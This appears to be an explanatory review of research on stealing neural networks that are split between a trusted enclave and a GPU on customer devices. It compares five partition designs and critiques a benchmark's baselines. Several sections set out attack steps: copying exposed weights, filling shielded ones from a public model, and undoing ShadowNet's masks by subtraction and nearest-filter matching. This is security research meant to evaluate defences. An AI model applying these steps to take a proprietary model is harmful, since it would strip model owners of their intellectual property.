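# Model stealing against neural networks split between a trusted enclave and an untrusted processor: what the experiments show

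## What is a partitioned network, and what is the partition meant to protect?

A partitioned network is a neural network that runs partly inside a hardware-protected area of a device, which the device's owner cannot read, and partly on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), where the owner can read everything. Researchers designed the arrangement for companies that ship a private model to hardware somebody else controls, such as a customer's phone or camera. The protected part is meant to stop the customer, or a competitor who buys the same phone, from copying the model, while running the rest on the GPU keeps it fast.

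Mobile apps traditionally sent their data to a model on the company's own servers, out of customers' reach. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, lists three advantages of running the model on the device instead: better privacy, because the user's data stay on the phone, shorter delays and the ability to work without a connection. The survey cites Google's Gemma 4 family, which has two variants for mobile use, as a sign that generative models are also moving onto devices. But the model's file is then stored on the customer's device, and an attacker can extract it by reverse-engineering the app or dumping the device's memory.

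The theft of a model may be a large loss for the company. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) counts a model as intellectual property if it has a custom architecture or if its maker trained it on proprietary data. *Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) names a business competitor as a possible thief, since training an accurate model takes substantial resources and private data, which a competitor that stole the model would not have to supply.

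### Enclaves, and why the whole model seldom goes into one

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel's version is called SGX, and most mobile phones have Arm's version, TrustZone. A TrustZone processor runs two "worlds", one normal and one secure. The phone's operating system runs in the normal world and cannot access the secure world's memory.

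To use an enclave, a company ships its model encrypted. The enclave sends back a signed statement identifying the code it is running, a step known as remote attestation. If the code is right, the company releases the decryption key. The enclave then decrypts the weights in its own memory, computes an answer and returns only the answer.

This is an unusual use of a security feature, because the attacker owns the machine. VanNostrand and colleagues assume that the user controls the operating system, has full access to memory and storage, and can copy anything that is ever unencrypted there. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks on five published partition designs, makes much the same assumptions. It also assumes that the enclave's isolation holds, and it excludes side channels, which are leaks through things like execution timing.

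Putting the whole model in the enclave works, but it is very slow. Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to about 50 times from Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom* (2018), but in that paper's comparison 50 is the lower bound on the GPU's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues timed three image classifiers on a desktop PC, the GPU was roughly 37, 66 and 76 times as fast as the enclave. One of the three, VGG16, processed 103 images a second on the GPU but only 1.55 in the enclave, where real-time use needs about 30.

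The enclave is slow mainly because it works without the GPU and has little memory. The SGX chips that Tramèr and Boneh used reserved 128 MB for the enclave, so running a larger model means repeatedly moving encrypted pages between the enclave and ordinary memory. Phones have even less enclave memory. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, one widely used TrustZone system gives an application roughly 7 MB, while MobileNet-v2, a network built for mobile devices, needs 630 MB to run.

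*Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate the two causes. It found that, for a simple network on a Raspberry Pi, the enclave itself added limited overhead, but loading the layers in and out to save memory slowed the computation a great deal. The comparison did not include a GPU, so it does not contradict the factor of 50.

Newer hardware relaxes the memory limit (Intel's TDX can encrypt up to 1 TB), but Zhang and colleagues expect GPUs to stay well ahead of this hardware. A phone's enclave can also include an accelerator, but *ASGARD* (2025) reports that existing methods require substantial changes to closed-source software.

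### Layers, weights and the public model

A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list for the next. As Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, write it, layer *l* computes

a^l = f(w^l a^(l−1) + b^l)

where a^(l−1) is the incoming list, w^l and b^l are the layer's weights and biases (the numbers that training adjusts), and f is a fixed non-linear function. Everything inside the brackets is linear, meaning multiplication and addition only. In image networks most of it is convolution: the layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has no weights at all. Papers on partitioning usually count these as separate layers, a linear one followed by a non-linear one. At the end of the chain the network has a score for each class,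 converts the scores into confidences and picks the top class as its predicted label.

Nearly all of the computation is linear. Shen and colleagues put convolution at 93.5% of the computation in VGG19, and Tramèr and Boneh put the non-linear steps at about 1.5% in the closely related VGG16. A fast scheme therefore has to run most of the linear layers on the GPU, even though those layers contain the weights.

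Few companies train those weights from scratch. Most start with a model pretrained on a large general dataset, typically ImageNet for pictures, which has 1,000 classes. They then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on their own, usually much smaller, dataset. Fine-tuning works because layers near the input detect general features such as colour, which are useful across tasks, while layers near the output are more specific to the task. Starting from a pretrained model generally gives better accuracy with less data and computing time, and Google and Meta both run public libraries of such models.

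A deployed model is usually built from a public one. Zhang and colleagues' threat model therefore assumes that the owner makes the private model (the victim, from here on) from a public model, and that the attacker can download the same public model or one of equivalent architecture. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights, so the private data leave traces throughout the network, not just in a few layers near the end.

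### What counts as stealing, and what the defender wants

Model stealing means building a surrogate, a copy that does the victim model's task about as well as the victim does. The attacker sends inputs to the victim, records the answers and trains the surrogate on the pairs. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may label this way. Zhang and colleagues keep it under 1% of the training data, which is fewer than 500 images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

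The two most important measures of a surrogate are accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly, and fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. If surrogate and victim each classify 90 out of 100 images correctly but err on different ones, their accuracy is identical but fidelity is only 80%. Accuracy matters to a competitor who wants a working product, while fidelity is more useful to someone who wants to find images that fool the victim.

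Neither number means much without something to compare it with, and Zhang and colleagues supply two baselines:

- The white-box baseline is the result when the whole model is exposed. The attacker simply copies it, and there is nothing left to train.
- The black-box baseline is the result when the enclave holds the whole model and only predicted labels come out. This attacker is not ignorant. He can still identify the public ancestor, start the surrogate from it and train on the victim's labels.

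For ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the white-box surrogate reaches 95.91% accuracy and the black-box one 19.88%. Guessing would give 10%.

Zhang and colleagues report relative accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy divided by the black-box baseline. Complete theft gives a relative accuracy of 4.8 in this example, but the maximum varies by dataset. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs in four classes, the same network has a black-box baseline of 45.41% and a white-box baseline of 90.78%, so complete theft gives only 2.0. The share of the gap recovered is easier to compare across tasks. It is the surrogate's accuracy minus the black-box baseline, divided by the white-box baseline minus the black-box baseline. On any dataset, it is zero for a surrogate at the black-box baseline and one for complete theft. A CIFAR-10 surrogate with 58% accuracy would have a relative accuracy of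 2.9 and would have recovered half of the gap.

The defender aims to ensure that **an attacker who reads everything outside the enclave is no better off than one who sees only the predicted labels.** A partition can therefore protect the model at most as well as hiding all of it would. The aim does not cover what the labels themselves reveal. An attacker who makes tens of thousands of queries may still train a usable copy of a fully hidden model, and Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to other defences.

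Returning only the predicted labels gives an attacker less information than also returning confidence scores. To check that this restriction was realistic, Zhang and colleagues looked at 24 popular Android apps covering eight tasks, from text recognition to face tracking, and found that all of them returned only labels.

Shen and colleagues set a stricter standard, borrowed from cryptography. An attacker with limited computing power should be unable to derive significant information about the weights from anything visible outside the enclave. A partition that leaves some private weights visible fails this standard. It could still meet the label-only aim if the visible weights did not help an attacker build a surrogate, but that has to be tested by experiment.

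### Five ways to split a network

Zhang and colleagues reviewed fifteen partitioning papers from 2018 to 2023 and set aside five that did not fit their threat model. Slalom was one of the five, because it hides the user's inputs from the GPU but not the weights. They sorted the other ten into five families and chose one design from each. Their example network has a convolution (Conv1), a ReLU (ReLU1), a second convolution (Conv2) and a second ReLU (ReLU2), in that order.

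DarkneTZ, the design of Mo and colleagues, shields the deep layers, which are nearest the output. The ordinary side of the device runs the early layers and passes their result to the enclave through a shared buffer. The enclave then decrypts the remaining layers, finishes the computation and returns the prediction. Mo and colleagues reasoned that late layers hold the most information about the particular training data. Memory and processor time also matter. The test board had 16 MiB of secure memory, and shielding only the last layer added about 3% to processor time.

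*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) shields the shallow layers, those nearest the input, to hide home-camera footage from the cloud or edge provider that processes it. The output of these layers still resembles the original picture, but the resemblance fades deeper in the network, so later layers can run elsewhere. Serdab was never meant to protect the weights, as Shen and colleagues also point out, so it would not have failed at its purpose if it turned out to be weak against model stealing. That weakness would still matter to anyone who shields shallow layers to protect a model.

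Magnitude, which Hou and colleagues published in 2022, splits the network within layers rather than between them. It keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in the enclave, wherever they occur, along with the ReLU layers. Given the same input, a large weight affects a layer's output more than a small one, so size is a natural but crude guide to importance.

SOTER, designed by Shen and colleagues, keeps randomly chosen middle layers in the enclave and disguises the layers it sends out. Multiplying all of a linear layer's weights by a number μ also multiplies its output by μ. The enclave therefore picks a secret μ, sends the scaled weights to the GPU and divides the result by μ when it comes back. With μ = 2, a weight of 0.3 appears outside as 0.6. An input of 5 then gives 3.0, which the enclave halves to get the correct 1.5. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by μ also multiplies its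 output by μ, as long as μ is positive. Shen and colleagues measured delays up to 72.6% lower than with the whole model in the enclave.

*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sends all the computationally heavy linear layers to the GPU, after disguising them by adding random masks to their filters and shuffling the filters' order. The enclave keeps the less demanding non-linear steps and the secrets needed to undo the disguise.

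On the four-layer example, and in the settings that Zhang and colleagues took from the original papers, the designs divide a network like this:

| Design | In the enclave, of the four layers | Setting in the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DarkneTZ | Conv2 and ReLU2 | The last (classification) layer |
| Serdab | Conv1 and ReLU1 | The first four layers |
| Magnitude | The largest weights of Conv1 and Conv2; both ReLUs | The largest 1% of weights |
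| SOTER | ReLU1 and Conv2, as one possible random draw | A random 20% of layers; the rest multiplied by a scalar |
| ShadowNet | ReLU1 and ReLU2 | All ReLU layers; every convolution outside, disguised |

(For SOTER the two papers count in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues' ratio is the share of eligible layers sent out to the GPU, and the benchmark's 20% is the share kept in.)

With these settings, Magnitude leaves 99% of the weights exposed outside the enclave, and DarkneTZ leaves every layer but one. ShadowNet is the extreme case because the ReLU layers it keeps in the enclave have no weights. All its convolution weights sit on the GPU, and their secrecy depends entirely on the disguise.

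### What the DarkneTZ evaluation tested

DarkneTZ reported encouraging results against a different attack, membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker read the activations and gradients of the visible layers. The target was AlexNet, a small image classifier, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. With nothing hidden, the attack had a precision of about 85%, meaning that about 85% of the images it flagged were training images. With the last layer in the enclave, precision fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Shielding early layers instead made little difference.

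Mo and colleagues did not try to rebuild the model, and another of their experiments suggests that the 50% figure is weak evidence about how hard rebuilding would be. They had the enclave control only the model's outputs, leaving all the other layers readable, and precision again dropped to around 50%. The attack seems to have depended heavily on the outputs, but an attacker who wants the weights can also use the readable layers.

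Shen and colleagues went further in evaluating SOTER. They ran model-stealing attacks and reported protection comparable to that of a fully shielded model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attackers in the original tests of DarkneTZ and Magnitude did not start from a public model. A thief who copies the exposed layers of DarkneTZ still lacks the last layer, which he must train from scratch unless he has a public model to take one from.

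## How does an attacker rebuild the model from its exposed part?

The attacker copies the exposed weights from the device, replaces the shielded ones with weights from a public model, and corrects the combined model with a small amount of training. Zhang and colleagues used this method against all five designs. It differs from the attacks in the original tests of DarkneTZ and Magnitude in using a public model.

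### What the attacker has to work with

Besides the exposed weights, the attacker has only the labels he can get by querying the victim, and his query budget is under 1% of the size of the training set. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, so he gets fewer than 500 labels, or under five per class on average. For UTKFace, which has 19,800 training images, he gets fewer than 198.

A label drawn from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so 500 labels carry at most about 1,660 bits, while ResNet18 has roughly 11 million weights. The attacker therefore has to learn nearly everything about the weights from the exposed layers and the public model.

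### The three steps

1. The attacker works out the victim's architecture and picks a public model with the same architecture or an equivalent one. The exposed layers give much of this away, since anyone who can read a layer's weights can count its filters and measure their size. Zhang and colleagues rely on existing techniques to infer the rest from the exposed part and the model's outputs.
2. He copies the public model and overwrites its weights with the victim's wherever he can read them. The shielded positions keep their public values.
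3. He sends his query images to the victim, records the labels and trains the copy on them.

The training runs automatically, but the attacker prepares the copy by hand because the layers he overwrites depend on the design. Against DarkneTZ he overwrites every layer except the last, and against Serdab every layer except the first four.

Against Magnitude, the attacker replaces individual weights in the public model with the victim's exposed ones. Suppose three neighbouring weights are 0.03, 0.81 and −0.04 in the public model and 0.02, 0.84 and −0.05 in the victim. Magnitude would shield the 0.84 because it is large. The surrogate would then start with 0.02, 0.81 and −0.05, and its only error would be 0.03, in the weight the attacker could not read.

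SOTER and ShadowNet disguise the weights they expose, so the attacker has to undo the disguise first. Zhang and colleagues wrote separate code to attack SOTER's secret multiplier. An attacker could find the multiplier by comparing the exposed weights with those of the public model. If a layer's exposed weights are consistently about twice the public ones, the multiplier is about two. ShadowNet's disguise takes more work to undo, as the second half of this section describes.

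In the third step, the attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to make it more confident in the victim's labels. The adjustments reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the surrogate's confidence in the victim's label. If the victim labels an image "cat" and the surrogate gives "cat" a confidence of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a confidence of 0.9, it is 0.11. Training treats the victim's mistakes as correct because the attacker has no other labels to use.

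This query-and-train procedure comes from Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz's *Knockoff Nets* (2019), where the victim was a complete black box but returned a probability for every class instead of just a label. That attacker also started from a public pretrained network, according to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019). Zhang and colleagues therefore added only the second step, copying the exposed weights.

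### Why a few hundred labels can be enough

All five designs split the model after the company has fine-tuned it, so the exposed layers have changed too. Zhang and colleagues consider this the root cause of the designs' weakness. A single weight may have moved only slightly from its public value, but together these shifts contain what the model learned from the private data. The attacker gets the shifts in the exposed layers exactly, without querying the model.

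The attacker does not know how fine-tuning changed the shielded weights, but it started from the public values, so those values are a much better guess than random numbers. He needs the labels only to correct the errors in that guess and make the public weights work with the ones copied from the exposed part. This is a far smaller job than the company's original fine-tuning, which used 50,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10.

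The public model helps least with the last layer, which DarkneTZ shields. An ImageNet model ends in 1,000 outputs and a CIFAR-10 classifier in ten, so the attacker cannot reuse the public layer and has to learn a new one from the labels. The layer's small size makes this easier. In ResNet18, it turns 512 features into ten scores using 5,130 of the model's 11 million weights and biases. The exposed layers before it also help, because they already compute features that the company tuned to tell those ten classes apart.

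The black-box attacker has the same public model and query budget but cannot do the second step, so he must learn the private changes in every layer from a few hundred labels. Any advantage the other attacker has over him therefore comes from the exposed weights.

### How ShadowNet disguises its filters

ShadowNet hides each filter it exposes by adding a mask, a block of random numbers of the same size. If w is a filter, f a mask and X the input to the layer, the GPU computes

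Conv(X, w + f) = Conv(X, w) + Conv(X, f)

The two sides are equal because convolution is linear. The enclave needs the first term on the right, so it has to subtract the second. Computing Conv(X, f) inside the enclave would be as slow as computing Conv(X, w) there, so offloading would save no time. ShadowNet therefore sends the masks to the GPU too, as if they were ordinary filters. The GPU returns both outputs, and the enclave, which keeps a record of which mask goes with which filter, only has to do a quick subtraction.

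Each extra filter takes GPU time, so ShadowNet shares a few masks among many filters. In the setting Sun and colleagues chose, a layer's 64 real filters share 12 masks, or more than five filters to a mask. The layer grows to 76 filters, and the GPU does about 20% more work on it.

ShadowNet then shuffles all 76 filters. The order matters because each filter produces one channel of the layer's output, and the next layer has separate weights for each channel. A surrogate with the right filters in the wrong order would apply those weights to the wrong channels.

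The enclave also adds random numbers to the data that pass between it and the GPU. Without them, an attacker could observe a layer's true inputs and outputs and solve linear equations for the weights. This protection does not affect the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which works on the stored filters rather than the data passing through them.

### How the attacker removes the masks and restores the order

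The GPU holds both the masked filter and the mask, so the attacker can recover the filter by subtracting one from the other. He does not know which of the 76 blocks are masks or which blocks belong together, but there are only 2,850 pairs to try.

The attacker also needs a way to recognise when a subtraction has removed the mask. The masks vary far more than real weights do, so the variance of a difference is large if it still contains a mask and small if the mask has cancelled. Zhang and colleagues set the dividing line at 0.01. Two kinds of pair give a variance below it. A masked filter minus its own mask gives the filter. A masked filter minus another with the same mask gives the difference between the two filters, which is not itself a filter of the network.

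Take a layer with just two filters of two weights each, (0.10, −0.20) and (0.05, 0.15), which share the mask (6, −9). The GPU then holds three blocks, in shuffled order:

- A = (6.10, −9.20)
- B = (6.05, −8.85)
- C = (6, −9)

The corresponding filters in the public model are (0.11, −0.19) and (0.04, 0.16), in that order. The attacker subtracts the blocks from one another and measures the Euclidean distance from each result to each public filter.

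| Subtraction | Result | Distance to first public filter | Distance to second public filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A − C | (0.10, −0.20) | 0.014 | 0.365 |
| B − C | (0.05, 0.15) | 0.345 | 0.014 |
| A − B | (0.05, −0.35) | 0.171 | 0.510 |

The mask cancels in all three rows. A − C and B − C are the real filters. Each is very close to a different public filter, so A − C belongs in the first position and B − C in the second. A − B is spurious and lies about twelve times as far from its nearest public filter as the real ones do from theirs. Reversing the subtraction (C − A, for instance) produces no competing match, since none of the reversed results is within 0.14 of a public filter.

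If the layer had a second mask, say (−5, 8), subtracting it from A would give (11.10, −17.20). Those numbers are far too large for a difference between real weights, so the attacker would throw that pair away. (Filters of two weights are too short for the 0.01 threshold itself to be meaningful, but real ones are longer. A filter in the first layer of a typical image network has 27 weights.)

On real networks, Zhang and colleagues assigned each recovered filter to the position of the nearest public filter in the same layer, and got more than 95% of the positions right. This suggests that fine-tuning had not moved the filters very far, because otherwise the nearest public filter would often have been the wrong one. The method needs the public model that the victim was fine-tuned from, not just any model of the same shape, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks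 to have similar filters in the same positions.

After this, the enclave hides few of the model's parameters. In an example block from Sun and colleagues, 1,728 of the 1,984 parameters are filter weights. The other 256 belong to a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the convolution's outputs, and ShadowNet keeps them in the enclave. The attacker starts these 256 parameters from their public values, then corrects them by training on the victim's labels.

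### Why the disguise looked safe

Sun and colleagues analysed the security of their masks. Their main result is a proof that an attacker who sees everything outside the enclave has no reason to prefer one candidate for the original filters to another. The candidates are all the filters that could have produced what the GPU holds, under every possible guess about which blocks are masks, which filter uses which mask and what the order was.

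The proof treats all the candidates as initially equally likely. That may be reasonable for an attacker who knows nothing about the filters, but an attacker with the public model has a very good idea of what they look like. In the example above, (0.10, −0.20) and (0.05, −0.35) are both possible filters, but the public model makes the first far more plausible.

Adding masks does little against subtraction, although the same analysis implies that more masks are safer because they enlarge the set of candidates. Even if every filter had its own mask, that mask would still be on the GPU. The attacker would have more pairs to try, but a single subtraction with the right pair would still recover the filter.

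Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps the disguised filters and trains an extra layer to untangle them. In their example block, this attacker would have to train 5,120 parameters, compared with 1,984 to train the original block from scratch, so they concluded that the disguised filters gave him no advantage. Their reasoning is fair for that attacker, but subtracting the masks requires no training, so the number of parameters doesn't measure how hard it is.

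In the design that Sun and colleagues describe, the company also multiplies each filter by a secret random number d before adding the mask. Zhang and colleagues leave this step out of their description of ShadowNet, so the 95% figure is evidence only about the masks and the shuffling, not the full disguise. With the multiplier, subtraction gives d × w instead of w. If d were 3, the first filter in the example would come out as (0.30, −0.60), which is no longer close to (0.11, −0.19), and a large enough d could also push the variance above the threshold. I would not expect this to protect the model, because (0.30, −0.60) still points in the same direction as the original filter, and an attacker can compare directions instead of distances.

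## How much of the model did the attacks recover?

Zhang and colleagues attacked each of the five designs on five image networks and four datasets, for a total of 100 attacks. The surrogate closed at least 80% of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines in 85 of them, and less than half of it in seven.

The networks were AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, UTKFace (whose four classes are racial categories) and STL-10, a smaller set of photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues measured each surrogate on test images that the victim had not trained on.

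The paper's 12 main cases come from three of the networks, and eight more in an appendix come from ResNet34 and VGG19. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, puts all 20 cases in one table without changing the individual results.

### Accuracy of the surrogates

These are the results for ResNet18, as percentages of test images that the surrogate classified correctly:

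| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box baseline | 95.91 | 81.63 | 87.45 | 90.78 |
| DarkneTZ | 87.55 | 70.11 | 86.03 | 85.65 |
| Serdab | 93.94 | 78.01 | 85.05 | 84.65 |
| Magnitude | 89.92 | 74.84 | 77.08 | 64.99 |
| SOTER | 92.61 | 79.28 | 80.83 | 76.43 |
| ShadowNet | 91.58 | 78.51 | 84.38 | 89.42 |
| Black-box baseline | 19.88 | 15.41 | 21.66 | 45.41 |

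DarkneTZ did comparatively well on CIFAR-100, where the share of the gap recovered was

(70.11 − 15.41) / (81.63 − 15.41) = 54.70 / 66.22 ≈ 83%

On STL-10 it was 98%. DarkneTZ protected all five networks best on CIFAR-100, probably because it shields only the last layer. With 100 classes, that layer has ten times as many outputs as with ten, and the attacker has to learn it from fewer than five labels per class. The surrogate still classified 70% of images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing.

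The next table gives the averages. Its two relative accuracy columns are as published, and the last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Relative accuracy, 12 main cases | Relative accuracy, 8 further cases | Average share of the gap recovered, all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 4.79 | 92% |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 4.21 | 88% |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 3.76 | 78% |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 4.87 | 87% |
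| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 4.98 | 93% |
| No protection | 4.28 | 5.01 | 100% |

The 12 accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list for ShadowNet on the main cases average 3.98, not the reported 4.28, which equals the figure for an unprotected model and would imply no protection at all. The other averages for the main cases agree with the listed accuracies to within 0.02. ShadowNet's discrepancy comes largely from AlexNet, where it held up fairly well on two datasets. It still did very badly in the other 18 cases, where the attacker recovered at least 94% of the gap.

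I wouldn't conclude much from the ranking of the other four. SOTER has the lowest relative accuracy of the five in the main cases and the second highest in the further ones. Zhang and colleagues give one figure per case, without reporting how much it varies over repeated runs, and a few unusual cases change the averages a lot.

### Agreement with the victim

Fidelity sometimes distinguishes surrogates that have similar accuracy. Against Serdab on VGG16 and CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 72.19% accuracy, close to the white-box baseline of 72.78%. But it gave the victim's answer on only 89% of test images, so some of its mistakes differed from the victim's.

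On ResNet18 and CIFAR-100, the surrogate stolen from SOTER was slightly more accurate than the one stolen from ShadowNet (79.28% against 78.51%), but it agreed with the victim less often (87% against 92%). The difference in agreement makes sense, because the attack on ShadowNet recovers the victim's own filters in nearly every layer, whereas the attack on SOTER has to relearn a fifth of the layers.

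The most complete theft was of AlexNet protected by ShadowNet. On both CIFAR datasets, the surrogate gave the same answer as the victim on all 10,000 test images, including about 4,400 in CIFAR-100 that both misclassified.

A difference of two or three points between designs could easily be noise, because the white-box results contain two discrepancies that Zhang and colleagues don't explain. A white-box attacker copies the victim, so fidelity should be exactly 100%, but the published values run from 93% to just under 100%. The white-box accuracies also differ from the accuracies they report elsewhere for the victims, by nearly four points for ResNet18 on UTKFace. The few cases in which a surrogate beat the white-box baseline could also be noise (SOTER's did on ResNet34 and CIFAR-10, with 93.10% against 91.05%).

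Zhang and colleagues also tested a use of the surrogate that doesn't require it to be accurate. They made small changes to images until the surrogate misclassified them, then checked whether the same images fooled the victim. With DarkneTZ, at least 95% of them did in every one of the 20 cases, compared with 4% to 27% under the black-box baseline. SOTER on AlexNet and UTKFace is a striking case. The attacker recovered only a quarter of the accuracy gap, but 93% of his altered images fooled the victim. (The published figures for Serdab on this test repeat its fidelity figures digit for digit, which must be a copying error.)

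The surrogates also leaked information about the training data. Zhang and colleagues ran membership inference, using each surrogate's confidence scores to infer whether an image had been in the training set. For DarkneTZ on AlexNet and CIFAR-100, they were right for 63% of images, compared with 78% with no protection and 50% for guessing. The hidden layer helped, but much less than in the original evaluation, where the attack had done no better than guessing.

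### How good is the black-box baseline?

Relative accuracy depends on the black-box baseline as much as on the attack, and the baseline here is surprisingly low. An attacker with a pretrained network and up to about 50 labelled CIFAR-10 images per class would normally do much better than 20%.

Zhang and colleagues made almost the same measurement again while testing their own defence, which exposes only public weights. In one version, the attacker knew the original victim's architecture and started from a public model with that architecture. He had no private weights to copy, so he differed from the black-box attacker only in getting his labels from the defended model instead of the original. The table gives the range over the five networks for both measurements.

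| | Guessing | Black-box baseline | Second measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 11–24% | 17–26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 11–17% | 6–21% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 15–22% | 17–42% |
| UTKFace | 25%, or about 46% for always naming the commonest class | 45–49% | 47–52% |

On UTKFace, the black-box attacker seems to have learned almost nothing about telling the four classes apart. About 10,000 of the roughly 22,000 faces have the label "White", so a program that always answered "White" would be right about 46% of the time. The figures for four of the five networks are within a percentage point of that.

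The same thing happened with text. Zhang and colleagues attacked BART, a language model, on three tasks with two possible answers each. When the enclave held the whole model, the surrogate scored 50.92% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones and 48.38% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, about the same as random guessing. It scored 68.87% at spotting paraphrases, but about 68% of the standard evaluation pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would score about the same.

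On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the baseline scored 24% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet18, but only 12% for ResNet34 and 11% for VGG19. Too few labels can't fully explain the low scores, because VGG19 also scored 11% on CIFAR-100, a much harder task with the same limit on labels. A network that can learn to reach 11% accuracy with 100 classes should do better than that with only ten.

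A more likely explanation is that the training went wrong. Zhang and colleagues took their settings from Knockoff Nets, an attack that usually trains on tens of thousands of labelled images. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.1. That is high for a pretrained network, and with only a few hundred images it could destroy useful features before the network learns anything to replace them. This is a guess, and there is some evidence against it, since the same settings evidently didn't ruin the weights that attackers copied from the exposed layers. Li and colleagues list the choice of training settings as a threat to the validity of their results, and answer that they followed earlier work. The comparison is therefore conventional, but the black-box attacker may still be weak.

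The two measurements also differ a lot from each other. For ResNet34 on STL-10, the first gave 21% and the second 42%. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the first gave 15% and the second 8%. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have run one attack under two names. The public part of their defence was itself a ResNet18, so an attacker who knew only the public part and one who knew the original victim's architecture would both have started from the same public ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, the attacker who knew only the public part reached 18%, and the one who knew the victim's architecture reached 8%.

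Later measurements by other groups are scarce. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested *TensorShield*, a defence that shields selected parts of a network. They used the benchmark's query cap and training settings, with four networks and four datasets that partly overlap with the benchmark's. They plot the black-box baseline but print no values. Their defence held the surrogate's accuracy to about 1.03 times that baseline, and they report that this was 28.54% lower, on average, than the accuracy under DarkneTZ and Serdab. In the benchmark's 12 main cases, the drop from DarkneTZ or Serdab to the black-box baseline is larger, at about 54 percentage points, or 69%.

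Exposed layers gave attackers a much smaller advantage in the later experiments, which a higher baseline would explain. But those experiments also used less accurate victim models (ResNet18 reached 61% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80% in the benchmark) and varied how many layers DarkneTZ and Serdab shielded. I consider this weak evidence that the benchmark's baseline is too low.

### What a low baseline changes

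A low baseline inflates relative accuracy. Sun, Jiang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the victim model is 90% accurate and the attacker reaches 60% when the whole model is shielded (the baseline) and 85% when it is partitioned. The relative accuracy is only 1.4, but the attacker has recovered 25 of the 30 points between the baseline and the victim, or 83% of the gap. The attack on DarkneTZ with ResNet18 and CIFAR-100 also recovered 83% of the gap, but its relative accuracy was 4.5. The partition failed equally badly in both cases, and the ratios differ only because the baselines are different.

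The benchmark's second measurement allows a similar check on real data. For the eight cases on ResNet34 and VGG19, using it in place of the original baseline has these effects:

| | Original baseline | Second measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative accuracy, no protection | 5.01 | 3.04 |
| Relative accuracy, DarkneTZ | 4.79 | 2.90 |
| Share of the gap recovered, DarkneTZ | 96% | 95% |

The ratios fall by about 40% while the share hardly moves. (The share would fall further if a competent black-box attack turned out to be much stronger than either measurement. With a baseline of 60% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, for example, DarkneTZ would have given up 77% of the gap instead of 89%.)

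The claim that exposed layers make the attacker's model about four times as accurate is therefore unreliable. The surrogates' accuracies, however, don't depend on the baseline. An attacker who copies the exposed part of a DarkneTZ-protected ResNet18 gets a CIFAR-10 classifier with 88% accuracy, compared with about 96% for the original model.

### The attacks that fell short

Seven attacks recovered less than half of the gap. This table sets them against both measurements of the black-box baseline:

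| Network and dataset | Design | Surrogate | Black-box baseline | Second measurement | White-box baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, STL-10 | SOTER | 37.60% | 15.26% | 17.14% | 76.55% |
| AlexNet, STL-10 | ShadowNet | 35.98% | 15.26% | 17.14% | 76.55% |
| AlexNet, UTKFace | SOTER | 58.86% | 48.62% | 47.00% | 90.01% |
| ResNet18, UTKFace | Magnitude | 64.99% | 45.41% | 51.63% | 90.78% |
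| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | Serdab | 30.88% | 12.07% | 26.45% | 91.05% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | Magnitude | 14.31% | 12.07% | 26.45% | 91.05% |
| ResNet34, UTKFace | Magnitude | 45.87% | 46.16% | 52.18% | 87.65% |

The results, taken at face value, show that Magnitude protected ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 almost as well as hiding the whole model, while keeping 1% of the weights in the enclave. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this result and describe the findings on ResNet34 and VGG19 as generally consistent with the main ones. Li and colleagues say that a design may perform differently on networks of the same family but different sizes, which is true but doesn't explain why Magnitude did so well here.

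Neither the network nor the dataset alone can explain why Magnitude resisted the attack on ResNet34 with CIFAR-10. With that same network and dataset, the attacks on DarkneTZ, SOTER and ShadowNet produced surrogates with accuracies between 86% and 93%. Attacks on Magnitude succeeded on ResNet34 with CIFAR-100, where the surrogate reached 75% accuracy, and on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, where it reached 90%.

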